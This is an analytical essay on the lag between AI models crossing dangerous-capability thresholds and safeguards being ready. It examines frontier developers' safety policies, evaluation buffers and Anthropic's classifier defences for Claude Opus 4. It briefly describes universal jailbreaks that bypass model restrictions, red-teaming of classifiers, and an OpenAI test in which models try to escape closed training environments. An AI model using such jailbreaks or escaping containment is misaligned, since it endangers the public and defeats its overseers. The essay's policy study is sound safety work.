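# The lag between crossing an AI capability threshold and having the required safeguards ready

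## What must happen between a warning and working safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised in advance to protect its model more strongly. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, began publishing such thresholds in 2023. Typical examples are the ability to help someone with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers usually also name the safeguards they will require for a model at or above each threshold. These required safeguards take time to build, and a model may cross the threshold before they exist. The safeguard lag is the time from the crossing until the required safeguards work.

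Most frontier developers have planned for a lag, at least in their written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety non-profit METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release if dangerous capabilities arrive before the protections do, and eight state conditions for halting development.

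The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such promises as if-then commitments. If tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, control how people use the model and monitor that use in real time. Developers set this trigger in advance because these risks may take significant resources and lead time to address, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a clear trigger should also keep developers from investing in safeguards too soon, but warns that extreme risks typically come without adequate warning signs, so developers may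 not have enough time to react. A developer that starts building safeguards only after the trigger is met therefore needs the trigger to come early.

### Two kinds of safeguard

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines. Developers therefore have to protect against both misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

Deployment safeguards stop users from misusing a model that the developer runs for them. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do and limit who gets access. Many also run classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. Security safeguards stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing the model's weights. They include encryption, access controls, checks on suppliers and traps for intruders. In a 2025 version of its *Responsible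 Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic expected its higher security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

Good deployment safeguards do not make up for poor security. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any classifier, and can probably remove its refusals with some further training. For that reason, Anthropic thought it might be difficult or impossible for a model with publicly released weights to pass the company's tests against misuse.

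### The steps in order

Between a new danger and a working protection, six things have to happen:

1. The capability appears, either during training or later, when somebody finds better prompts or tools for a finished model.
2. An evaluation detects it.
3. Managers decide that the model needs the higher safeguards.
4. Engineers build the safeguards, or finish the ones they have already begun.
5. Testers try to defeat the safeguards, and engineers repair what fails.
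6. The developer switches the safeguards on, for everyone who uses the model and in every place that holds its weights.

Developers infer the first step from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do for a determined attacker. Testers may ask the model biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts, or run uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices with a task. An attacker may get around the model's refusals, so testers should use a version without them. They should also give the model the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could supply.

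An evaluation may still come too late because developers test only at intervals. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes regular tests as a running indicator of danger, but a capability that appears the day after one round goes unnoticed until the next. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full round after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training progress that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Tests can also miss capabilities a model already has. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, faults developers' policies for falling short of the risk management of mature industries, but credits Anthropic with acknowledging that a developer cannot fully trust any test to reflect everything an advanced model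 can do.

Both problems have a partial remedy. A developer can set its evaluation to give a warning while the model is still below the threshold, leaving a margin called a safety buffer. Managers can also apply the higher safeguards before they are sure that a model has crossed the threshold, which is called precautionary activation. Under Anthropic's policy, the company treated a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Precautionary activation has become common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced early-warning alerts or said that they could not rule out a crossing.

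### Counting the days

The steps add up to a simple formula. Count days from the crossing, so that the crossing itself is day 0. Then

ready date = *d* + *k* + (*b* − *p*)

where

- *d* is the day the evaluation fires, negative if it fires before the crossing;
- *k* is the number of days managers take to decide;
- *b* is the build time, from the start of work to a safeguard that passes its tests;
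- *p* is the number of those build days that engineers have already completed when the decision comes.

If the ready date is positive, it is the safeguard lag in days. If it is zero or negative, the safeguards are ready in time. The figures in these three examples are invented.

| Example | *d* | *k* | *b* | *p* | Ready date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late alarm, no preparation | 30 | 14 | 180 | 0 | day 224 |
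| Late alarm, 150 days of work already done | 30 | 14 | 180 | 150 | day 74 |
| Alarm 120 days early, no preparation | −120 | 14 | 180 | 0 | day 74 |

In the first case, the evaluation gives a warning 30 days after the crossing, managers take 14 days to respond, and engineers need 180 days to build the safeguards from nothing, so the lag is 30 + 14 + 180 = 224 days. In the second, engineers have done 150 days of the work before the warning, which reduces the lag to 30 + 14 + 30 = 74 days. The third developer has done no work in advance, but its warning comes 150 days earlier than in the first case, so its lag is also −120 + 14 + 180 = 74 days. A day of preparation therefore shortens the lag as much as a day of earlier warning. With these values of *k* and *b*, a developer has no lag if its days of warning before the crossing and its days of completed work add up to 194. A developer with both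 the earlier warning and the 150 days of work would be ready 76 days before the crossing.

Some developers have in effect promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model crosses the threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, requires them to be in place beforehand, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If they are not, G42 is to restrict the model's deployment or pause its further development, depending on which kind of safeguard is missing.

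Preparation and early warning have different weaknesses, however. Preparation costs money before anyone knows whether the safeguard is necessary, and engineers may prepare the wrong thing. Anthropic conceded that it could not anticipate which measures would suit models far beyond the current frontier, which limits how large *p* can be for the higher thresholds. Early warning comes from a safety buffer, which is a margin of capability, so the number of days it provides depends on how fast models improve. If progress doubles in speed and the developer changes nothing, the 120 days of warning in the third example shrink to 60, and the lag grows from 74 days to 134.

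The formula also requires a separate calculation for each safeguard, because each has its own build time and head start. A developer that needs both classifiers and weight security is ready only when the later of the two is finished.

### Delay and exposure

The consequences of a lag depend on what happens to the model in the meantime. If the developer withholds the model, customers wait and the developer loses revenue. If people use the model without the required safeguards, or if thieves could steal its weights, the lag leaves people exposed to the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce.

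A single lag may include both exposure and delay. Suppose that customers are already using the model when somebody finds a better way to prompt it, which takes it across the threshold, and that the developer withdraws it as soon as managers decide. In the first two examples, they decide on day 44, so the lag includes 44 days of exposure, followed by 180 days of delay in the first example and 30 in the second. In the third, managers decide 106 days before the crossing and can withdraw the model in time, which leaves 74 days of delay and no exposure to misuse. Early warning and preparation can each bring the ready date forward by the same amount, but only early warning shortens the period in which the developer does not know that it has a model to withhold.

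Withdrawing a model does not protect its weights, which stay on the same servers. If security lags, the weights remain exposed to theft until they are secured or moved out of reach. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for moving them to an isolated network and, as a last resort, deleting them.

The isolated network is an interim measure, a quicker substitute that a developer uses until the required safeguards are ready. For deployment, the developer might block all answers on a dangerous subject or send questions about it to a weaker model. Anthropic asked that interim measures give the same level of assurance as the full standard. Developers would probably still build the full standard because interim measures can make a model less useful. For example, a model that answers no questions about viruses is fairly safe but of little help to a virologist.

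Delays of several weeks or months have become common in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Delays can also affect internal work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and the higher standards caused significant costs and delays.

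In November 2026, Anthropic similarly paused the release of new frontier models and limited its own employees' use of one, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Accounts differ on the length of the pause. Johnson gives six weeks, with a possible extension in January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* applies the six weeks to the early training of Anthropic's next model and gives no end date for the pause in releases.

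Some delays may never end. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that employees of both companies doubt their employers can ever safely release certain internal models. If the employees are right, *b* has no known value for those models, so the formula gives no ready date.

### Switched on and effective

The lag in the formula ends on the day the safeguards work, and a safeguard can run for months without working well enough. For example, Anthropic already had classifiers against misuse when it paused in November 2026, but Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also describes the risk of misuse as depending both on which safeguards developers put in place and on how they test them.

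An engineer can confirm in minutes that a classifier is running, but to learn whether it is effective, the developer must have people try hard to get past it (red-teaming) and decide beforehand what would count as failure. This is why the Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds. Developers first ask whether the model has the dangerous capability, then whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is low enough to go on. Anthropic's test for the second threshold was that realistic attackers should be highly unlikely to extract seriously dangerous help consistently. The company gave no number of hours for the red-teaming and no fixed pass mark. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does have a pass mark, which METR quotes: a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal list covering biology and chemistry. A number is easier to check, but a fixed list of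 questions is a weaker test than an inventive attacker, who can rephrase a question until the model answers.

Security is harder to judge, since a successful theft may leave no trace. Developers have to rely on audits and on experts hired to attempt break-ins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another test, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape the closed environments where it trains new ones. The company evaluates both the model and the safeguards before research use, before use by employees and before release, because a safeguard that suffices at one stage may fail when the model gains more access.

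A failed test delays the date when safeguards are ready. Suppose the developer in the second example switches on its classifier on day 74 as planned, red-teamers break it the same week, and repairs take 40 days. The lag is then 114 days rather than 74, and if the model goes on sale when the classifier is switched on, the last 40 days are exposure. Safeguards that pass can also become inadequate later as attackers find new methods and developers train stronger models, so Anthropic required its managers to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

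## The first safety policies and the time they allowed, 2023 to 2024

Promises of this kind go back to a proposal by METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies how capable a model it can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. The developer also explains how it will catch early warning signs promptly and how it will respond to them. METR expected widespread use of good policies to significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, but presented them as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own.

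To catch warning signs promptly, a developer has to decide how often to test and how far below the threshold a warning should trigger. Anthropic, which says it was the first major AI company to publish a safety policy of this kind, set a number for each.

### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). The company's models at the time required ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, consisted of deployment and security standards aimed mainly at non-state attackers such as criminals and terrorists.

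Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Because a model could still overshoot a threshold between tests, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer, with evaluations that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern.

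Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. If Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, the alarm does not go off, and the next test is due at 396. The alarm goes off at that test, but effective compute can then grow only by a factor of about 1.5 before the model reaches the threshold. In the worst case, the wait between tests uses up most of the buffer. The rest allowed training to continue during the evaluations.

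Once the alarm had gone off, the next step depended on security. If the measures for the next level existed, Anthropic would activate them and train on. If not, it would pause training and examine the model, with three possible outcomes:

- The evaluation was overly cautious and the model was not close to the threshold. Anthropic would write new evaluations, update the policy and resume.
- The model was close to the threshold. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
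- The model had already crossed. Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately, and its executives would decide whether to delete them.

Under a separate rule, if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop selling it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

In the previous section's formula, pausing training keeps the model short of day 0 until the safeguards are ready. A developer that follows this rule delays training if its safeguards are unfinished, so nobody is exposed to a model that has crossed the threshold. This works only if the alarm comes before the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic trusted its buffer enough to expect that it would seldom have to withdraw a model from customers.

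Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to become binding within a year or two and to require substantial effort, investment and planning. It had already started on the security measures. Before a model's release, experts would spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. However, it warned that higher levels might sometimes require research breakthroughs. Developers can't reliably predict how long a breakthrough will take, so neither the buffer nor the budget could guarantee that safeguards requiring one would be ready in time.

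### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set a shorter interval between evaluations in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It promised to run them as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It gave no figure for a buffer, but it acknowledged that some protections, such as stronger security, need enough lead time, and it planned to forecast dangerous capabilities so that this work could start early. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower on a four-step scale, and could continue developing one only if that risk was no higher than High, the third step. The company replaced these rules in 2025.

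Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early-warning evaluations were meant to flag a model that might reach a threshold before the next round of tests, with a safety buffer that the company called adequate but did not quantify. If they flagged a model before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or use more precise evaluations to make sure the model stayed below the threshold. Google DeepMind thought the models of the time did not yet pose these risks, and it planned to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

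| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Calendar interval | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | None given | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | "Adequate", no figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of post-training gains | No fixed figure |

A longer interval between tests requires a larger buffer. A developer that tests at every doubling of effective compute can overshoot its warning threshold by a factor of almost two, so a 3x buffer would leave some margin. Google DeepMind's interval allowed an overshoot of almost six, so even Anthropic's 6x buffer would have left it almost no margin in the worst case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish their buffers, so outsiders could not work out how much warning either company expected to have.

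### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy. It found that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x buffer because its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

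The missing buffer is by far the most serious of these, because without it nobody knows whether the alarm will come before or after a model crosses the threshold. With a buffer of several months, three days would hardly matter.

Anthropic rewrote its rules accordingly in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It planned a quick preliminary check of each model, followed by a comprehensive assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The assessment and the decision that followed should "ideally" take about a month, but this was not a deadline.

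The company also put the burden of proof on its staff, who had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether they had succeeded. If they had not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic kept all of this wording in version 2.2 of May 2025, and applied it to Claude Opus 4 the same month. The changes in between mostly concerned the definitions of the higher thresholds and which insiders the security standard had to protect against. Anthropic kept the framework until its rewrite of February 2026, the first of several that year according to its list of versions.

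According to the policy's changelog, teams on the three-month schedule had to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. The longer interval is a reasonable trade if it produces much better tests, but it also lets more untested progress build up. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, which is a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If these gains come on top of an almost fourfold increase from training, the worst-case total between two tests rises from about 5.3x, which a 6x buffer would have covered, to about 6.9x, which it would not.

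Instead of relying on the fixed buffer, staff had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve with further training and better prompting before the next round. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were in place. This limit could serve the same purpose as a buffer, but the officer did not have to impose it.

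### How long a fourfold increase lasts

An interval in effective compute has no fixed length in days. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold increase takes

*t* = ln 4 / ln *g* years.

At 15x a year, this is 1.386 / 2.708 = 0.51 years, or about six months. At 30x, it is about five months. Both rates are round figures chosen for illustration. Anthropic gives a derivation for only one rate, 35x a year, which is an average for 2018 to early 2024. The policy uses that rate for a different purpose, to define a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Anthropic multiplied three estimates: 4.2x a year from growth in training compute, 2.8x from more efficient algorithms and 3x from post-training improvements. It took the first two from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, and called the third informal.

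It is debatable whether the 3x belongs in the calculation. Under the 2024 policy, effective compute measured the performance of pretrained models, and the six-month clock covered improvements made after pretraining. Leaving out the 3x gives 4.2 × 2.8, or about 11.8x a year.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Time for 2x | Time for 4x | Time for 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8x (without post-training gains) | 3.4 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
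| 15x (assumed) | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30x (assumed) | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 35x (with post-training gains) | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

Large errors in the growth rate change these times fairly little. If growth were 70x a year rather than 35x, a fourfold increase would still take 3.9 months. The greater uncertainty is whether the average applies to any particular model. Developers train models in separate runs, and effective compute rises much faster within a run than from year to year. If a run lasts 100 days and uses the same amount of compute every day, it has used a quarter of its total by day 25, so the last fourfold increase takes 75 days. The last 1.5-fold increase, which is all that the 2023 buffer left in the worst case, takes 33 days. A developer that tested only finished models could therefore miss most of its warning, which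 is presumably why Anthropic included tests during training.

The yearly rate gives at least a rough idea of how much work a developer should have done beforehand. At 35x, a 6x buffer lasts 184 days if the tests detect the model as soon as it enters the buffer. In the worst case, they detect it when only the last factor of 1.5 remains, which lasts 42 days. The invented developer from the previous section needs 14 days to decide and 180 to build. With the earlier detection, its safeguards are ready on day −184 + 14 + 180 = 10. With the later one, they are ready on day −42 + 14 + 180 = 152. Unless it stops training, the developer must therefore have done between 10 and 152 days of the work beforehand to avoid a lag, and somewhat more if the tests take a month. Even under the most precise of the early policies, a developer would not have had enough warning to build a six-month safeguard from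 nothing.

### Tests that miss

These calculations assume that a test detects a dangerous capability whenever the model has it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop that assumption in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. Their mathematical model places danger on a single scale, *y*, and gives the tests a sensitivity *r*(*y*) at each point on it. Evaluators estimate a system's danger by the highest level at which any test finds the capability. The tests may miss a capability but never give a false alarm, so the estimate is either correct or too low.

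Suppose that the threshold is *y*\* and that the true level of danger has risen to *y*ₜ. The probability that the tests have detected the crossing is then

P = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). Detection becomes more likely as the system moves further past the threshold, and more sensitive tests reach the same probability of detection with a smaller overshoot.

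In an illustrative example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and let danger rise by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to *k* values of 2 and 0.5. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. The less sensitive tests take 1.5 steps on average, and in just under 10% of cases they never detect it.

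The results are much worse if evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous capabilities. When sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the better tests miss about 10% of crossings and the weaker ones 40%. The average lag of the weaker tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it leaves out the crossings they miss. A developer that judged its tests by average lag alone might think they had improved. If the threshold lies in the range where tests are sparse, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

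These steps are units of progress, not days, and the numbers are not estimates of any real test. According to the paper, its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and *r* is hard to infer from published evaluations. The formula still shows how much a buffer depends on the tests behind it. If the alarm is set *B* units below the threshold, the probability that it goes off before the crossing is 1 − exp(−*kB*). With a buffer of one unit, this is 86% for the better tests and 39% for the weaker ones. The weaker tests would need a buffer of four units to reach 86%. A figure such as 6x is therefore not very informative unless the developer also knows how often its tests miss.

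Bova and colleagues also find that evaluators who concentrate on a distant threshold may miss the upward trend towards it, which may lead the developer to invest too little in preparation. If evaluators test only just above the level of today's models, they may increasingly underestimate danger as models improve. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. They also expect competition to reduce the time and money available for new tests, and expect developers close to a release date to dismiss early warnings as false positives. Anthropic's 2023 rules would have permitted such a dismissal, since the company could declare an evaluation overly cautious after a model had triggered it. Before resuming training, however, the company had to confirm that the model was not close to the threshold and amend the policy with its board's approval.

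### Are buffers guesswork?

A buffer in effective compute gives predictable warning only if dangerous abilities improve steadily with effective compute. If an ability appears suddenly, a model may show no sign of it in one test and cross the threshold before the next. Here the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right to complain that these policies fall short of the risk management of mature industries. A bridge engineer can choose a safety factor from measured loads and a long record of failures. Nobody had comparable data for an AI system that could help make a biological weapon, so Anthropic had little basis for choosing 6x.

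Anthropic replied that rough predictions were tolerable because capabilities had so far improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. This defence was probably fair for its 2024 models. It is less convincing for future ones, because the policy existed for the models whose abilities were hardest to predict.

Another possibility is to space the thresholds according to risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tentatively suggests setting the ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below the ASL-4 threshold, with both measured as risk before any safeguards. That would leave a wide gap between the levels, but a developer would still have to guess how quickly models will cross it.

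The stronger answer is the burden of proof that Anthropic introduced in 2024, which requires staff to show that a model is safely below the threshold. When a fixed test result triggers the safeguards, a weak test is dangerous because it may not trigger them. Under Anthropic's approach, a weak test leaves staff unable to show that the model is safely below the threshold, so the safeguards come early and the buffer is wider when the company knows less. Anthropic expected a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

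The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient proof. In 2023, Anthropic had at least one numerical trigger, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could act autonomously. From October 2024, the decision depended on the judgement of two senior people at a company with a strong commercial interest in releasing the model. They would hear internal and external criticism, probably before deciding in high-stakes cases, and would share their decision with the board. Neither the critics nor the board had a stated right to overrule them. The old rules also left room for judgement, though less of it. The new rule seems to work better than the old ones if management is honestly uncertain, but worse if management wants a particular answer.

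### If the safeguards are not ready

Under the 2024 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first use the interim measures described in the previous section, which had to "provide the same level of assurance" as the full standard. It could also make its automated monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, the company would choose those that changed the least for customers.

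If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers one below the threshold until the deployment standard was met. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. The company expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. Deleting the weights would be expensive, because the company would lose the product of the entire training run, and would not affect any copy already stolen.

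Anthropic's policy also barred it from training another model of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. The company defined "comparable" as equal or greater effective compute, and would monitor new models during pretraining and pause any that reached that level. Without this rule, it could have isolated one dangerous model while producing more on less secure machines. The rule also gave Anthropic a good reason to finish its security work quickly, since its next model depended on that work.

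Anthropic faced no similar pressure to finish the deployment safeguards. It considered meeting the security standard enough for training to continue, even if it had not met the deployment standard. It also set no deadline for replacing the interim deployment safeguards with the full ones. A model could therefore remain on sale with temporary protections for as long as managers thought them adequate, even while the company trained its successor. The 2023 policy was stricter in one respect, because it required a detailed post-mortem and a policy change after a serious emergency with a deployed model, which the 2024 fallback rules did not.

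Interim measures also faced less scrutiny than the safeguards they replaced. For the full standard, Anthropic required a written Safeguards Report arguing that the protections worked, asked for internal and outside criticism, and promised to publish a summary when it deployed the model. For interim measures, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the plan and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The rules for interim measures did not mention a report, red-teaming or publication. Yet the claim that a quick substitute is as good as the full standard needs at least as much testing as the full standard does.

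There are some good replies to this objection. An interim measure had to give the same assurance as the required safeguards, so a weak substitute would have breached the policy. Anthropic had also promised to notify the US government of any model that required more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission an outside review about once a year. And if a model already on sale turned out to be dangerous, writing a long report before taking the first countermeasure would prolong the exposure.

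These replies justify acting before the paperwork is complete, but not leaving it undone. The outside review checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, so it did not establish whether the safeguards worked. The notice to the government covered the model's need for protection but not the quality of any substitute safeguard. Anthropic could have acted just as quickly and added scrutiny by requiring a report within, say, 30 days of introducing an interim measure, along with a date for meeting the full standard.

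The time that Anthropic allowed itself for safeguards also depended partly on how careful its competitors were. The policy contained an exception for cases where another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its model would add little to the danger. This could remove the lag without any work on safeguards, but Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

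## Anthropic's biology safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model could significantly help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not concluded that it could. Anthropic therefore described the safeguards as a precaution, which it might remove if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

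### From plan to activation

Anthropic published a non-binding plan for these safeguards on 15 October 2024, 219 days before it activated them. On 24 February 2025, 87 days before activation, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged to be far enough below the threshold for the existing ASL-2 protections. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon, and the company expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 safeguards even if tests had not yet shown that they were necessary, because it wanted them ready before they became compulsory and expected to need practice in running them.

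| Date | Event | Days before activation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic publishes its plan for ASL-3 safeguards | 219 |
| January 2025 | Researchers publish the classifier method | 111 to 141 |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Outsiders try to break a demonstration version | 108 to 101 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the warning | 87 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 evaluations in advance | 52 |
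| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the security standard | 8 |
| 18 May 2025 | The last bug bounty before launch ends | 4 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | 0 |

Building all the safeguards took longer than 219 days, because much of the work began before the plan. In October 2024, Anthropic said that its teams were already building the deployment safeguards and that many of the security measures were in place. It had written about one of those measures, two-party control of model weights, in July 2023. In 2024 it had also started a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, to test what it called its next-generation safeguards.

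The head start probably mattered a great deal. If Anthropic had begun on 24 February and needed 219 days, it would have finished on 1 October 2025, 132 days after it launched Opus 4. This estimate may be too low because it ignores the work from before October 2024, or too high because a company with a finished model and no safeguards would presumably work faster.

Anthropic launched Opus 4 and its safeguards on the same day, 22 May 2025, so the public never had access to the model without them. But the weights existed before then, and Anthropic's policy applied to stored models as well as released ones. The company did not say when each security control took effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights had full ASL-3 protection against theft for as long as they needed it.

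### Why Anthropic could not rule out a crossing

Anthropic calls the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic judges whether a model has reached the threshold by comparing what people with a basic technical education could achieve with full access to the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes these people have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

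Nobody can safely run that comparison to the end, so testers have to use proxy tasks that each cover a small part of the process and then judge what the results would mean for a real attempt.

On some of these tasks, Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported better results on tasks about acquiring viruses, more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers, and greater skill in using tools and carrying out long tasks. Some outside testers told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

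Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Kaplan also said that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices in internal tests.

Most of this evidence compares Opus 4 with weaker models. It makes it more likely that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it does not show that a novice using the model could complete every step. Anthropic acknowledged that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 at release. More than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A fixed trigger might have let Anthropic wait for proof of danger and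 sell Opus 4 under ASL-2 for all of that time, but the burden of proof it had adopted in 2024 prevented this.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic consulted specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, and concluded that making biological weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails and usually includes at least one step where people get stuck. A model would mostly help through repeated conversations over a long period, so Anthropic designed its deployment safeguards to prevent that kind of help and did not try to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

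It concentrated instead on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak works reliably across many questions. An attacker who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic's main defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, which it made in three steps:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that are related to weapons but may be legitimate.
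2. They used the constitution to generate artificial prompts and answers of each kind.
3. They trained language models on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and allow the others.

Examples of possibly legitimate use are probably the most valuable for training. A classifier can easily distinguish cooking questions from requests for help making a pathogen, but it must also handle questions from vaccine researchers, which may resemble an attacker's. Artificial examples also save time, because engineers can change the constitution and generate a new training set without waiting for real attacks.

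In the October 2024 plan, the classifier for answers updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop a dangerous answer partway through without delaying harmless answers for a check at the end.

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which followed thousands of hours of red-teaming. To decide whether an answer gave an attacker what he had asked for, graders checked whether it covered a minimum number of expected topics, with some allowance for incomplete answers that still made significant progress. This is a sensible way to score an attack, since a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and still produce answers too poor to be useful. Anthropic's own red-teamers found that some jailbreaks significantly reduced the model's abilities.

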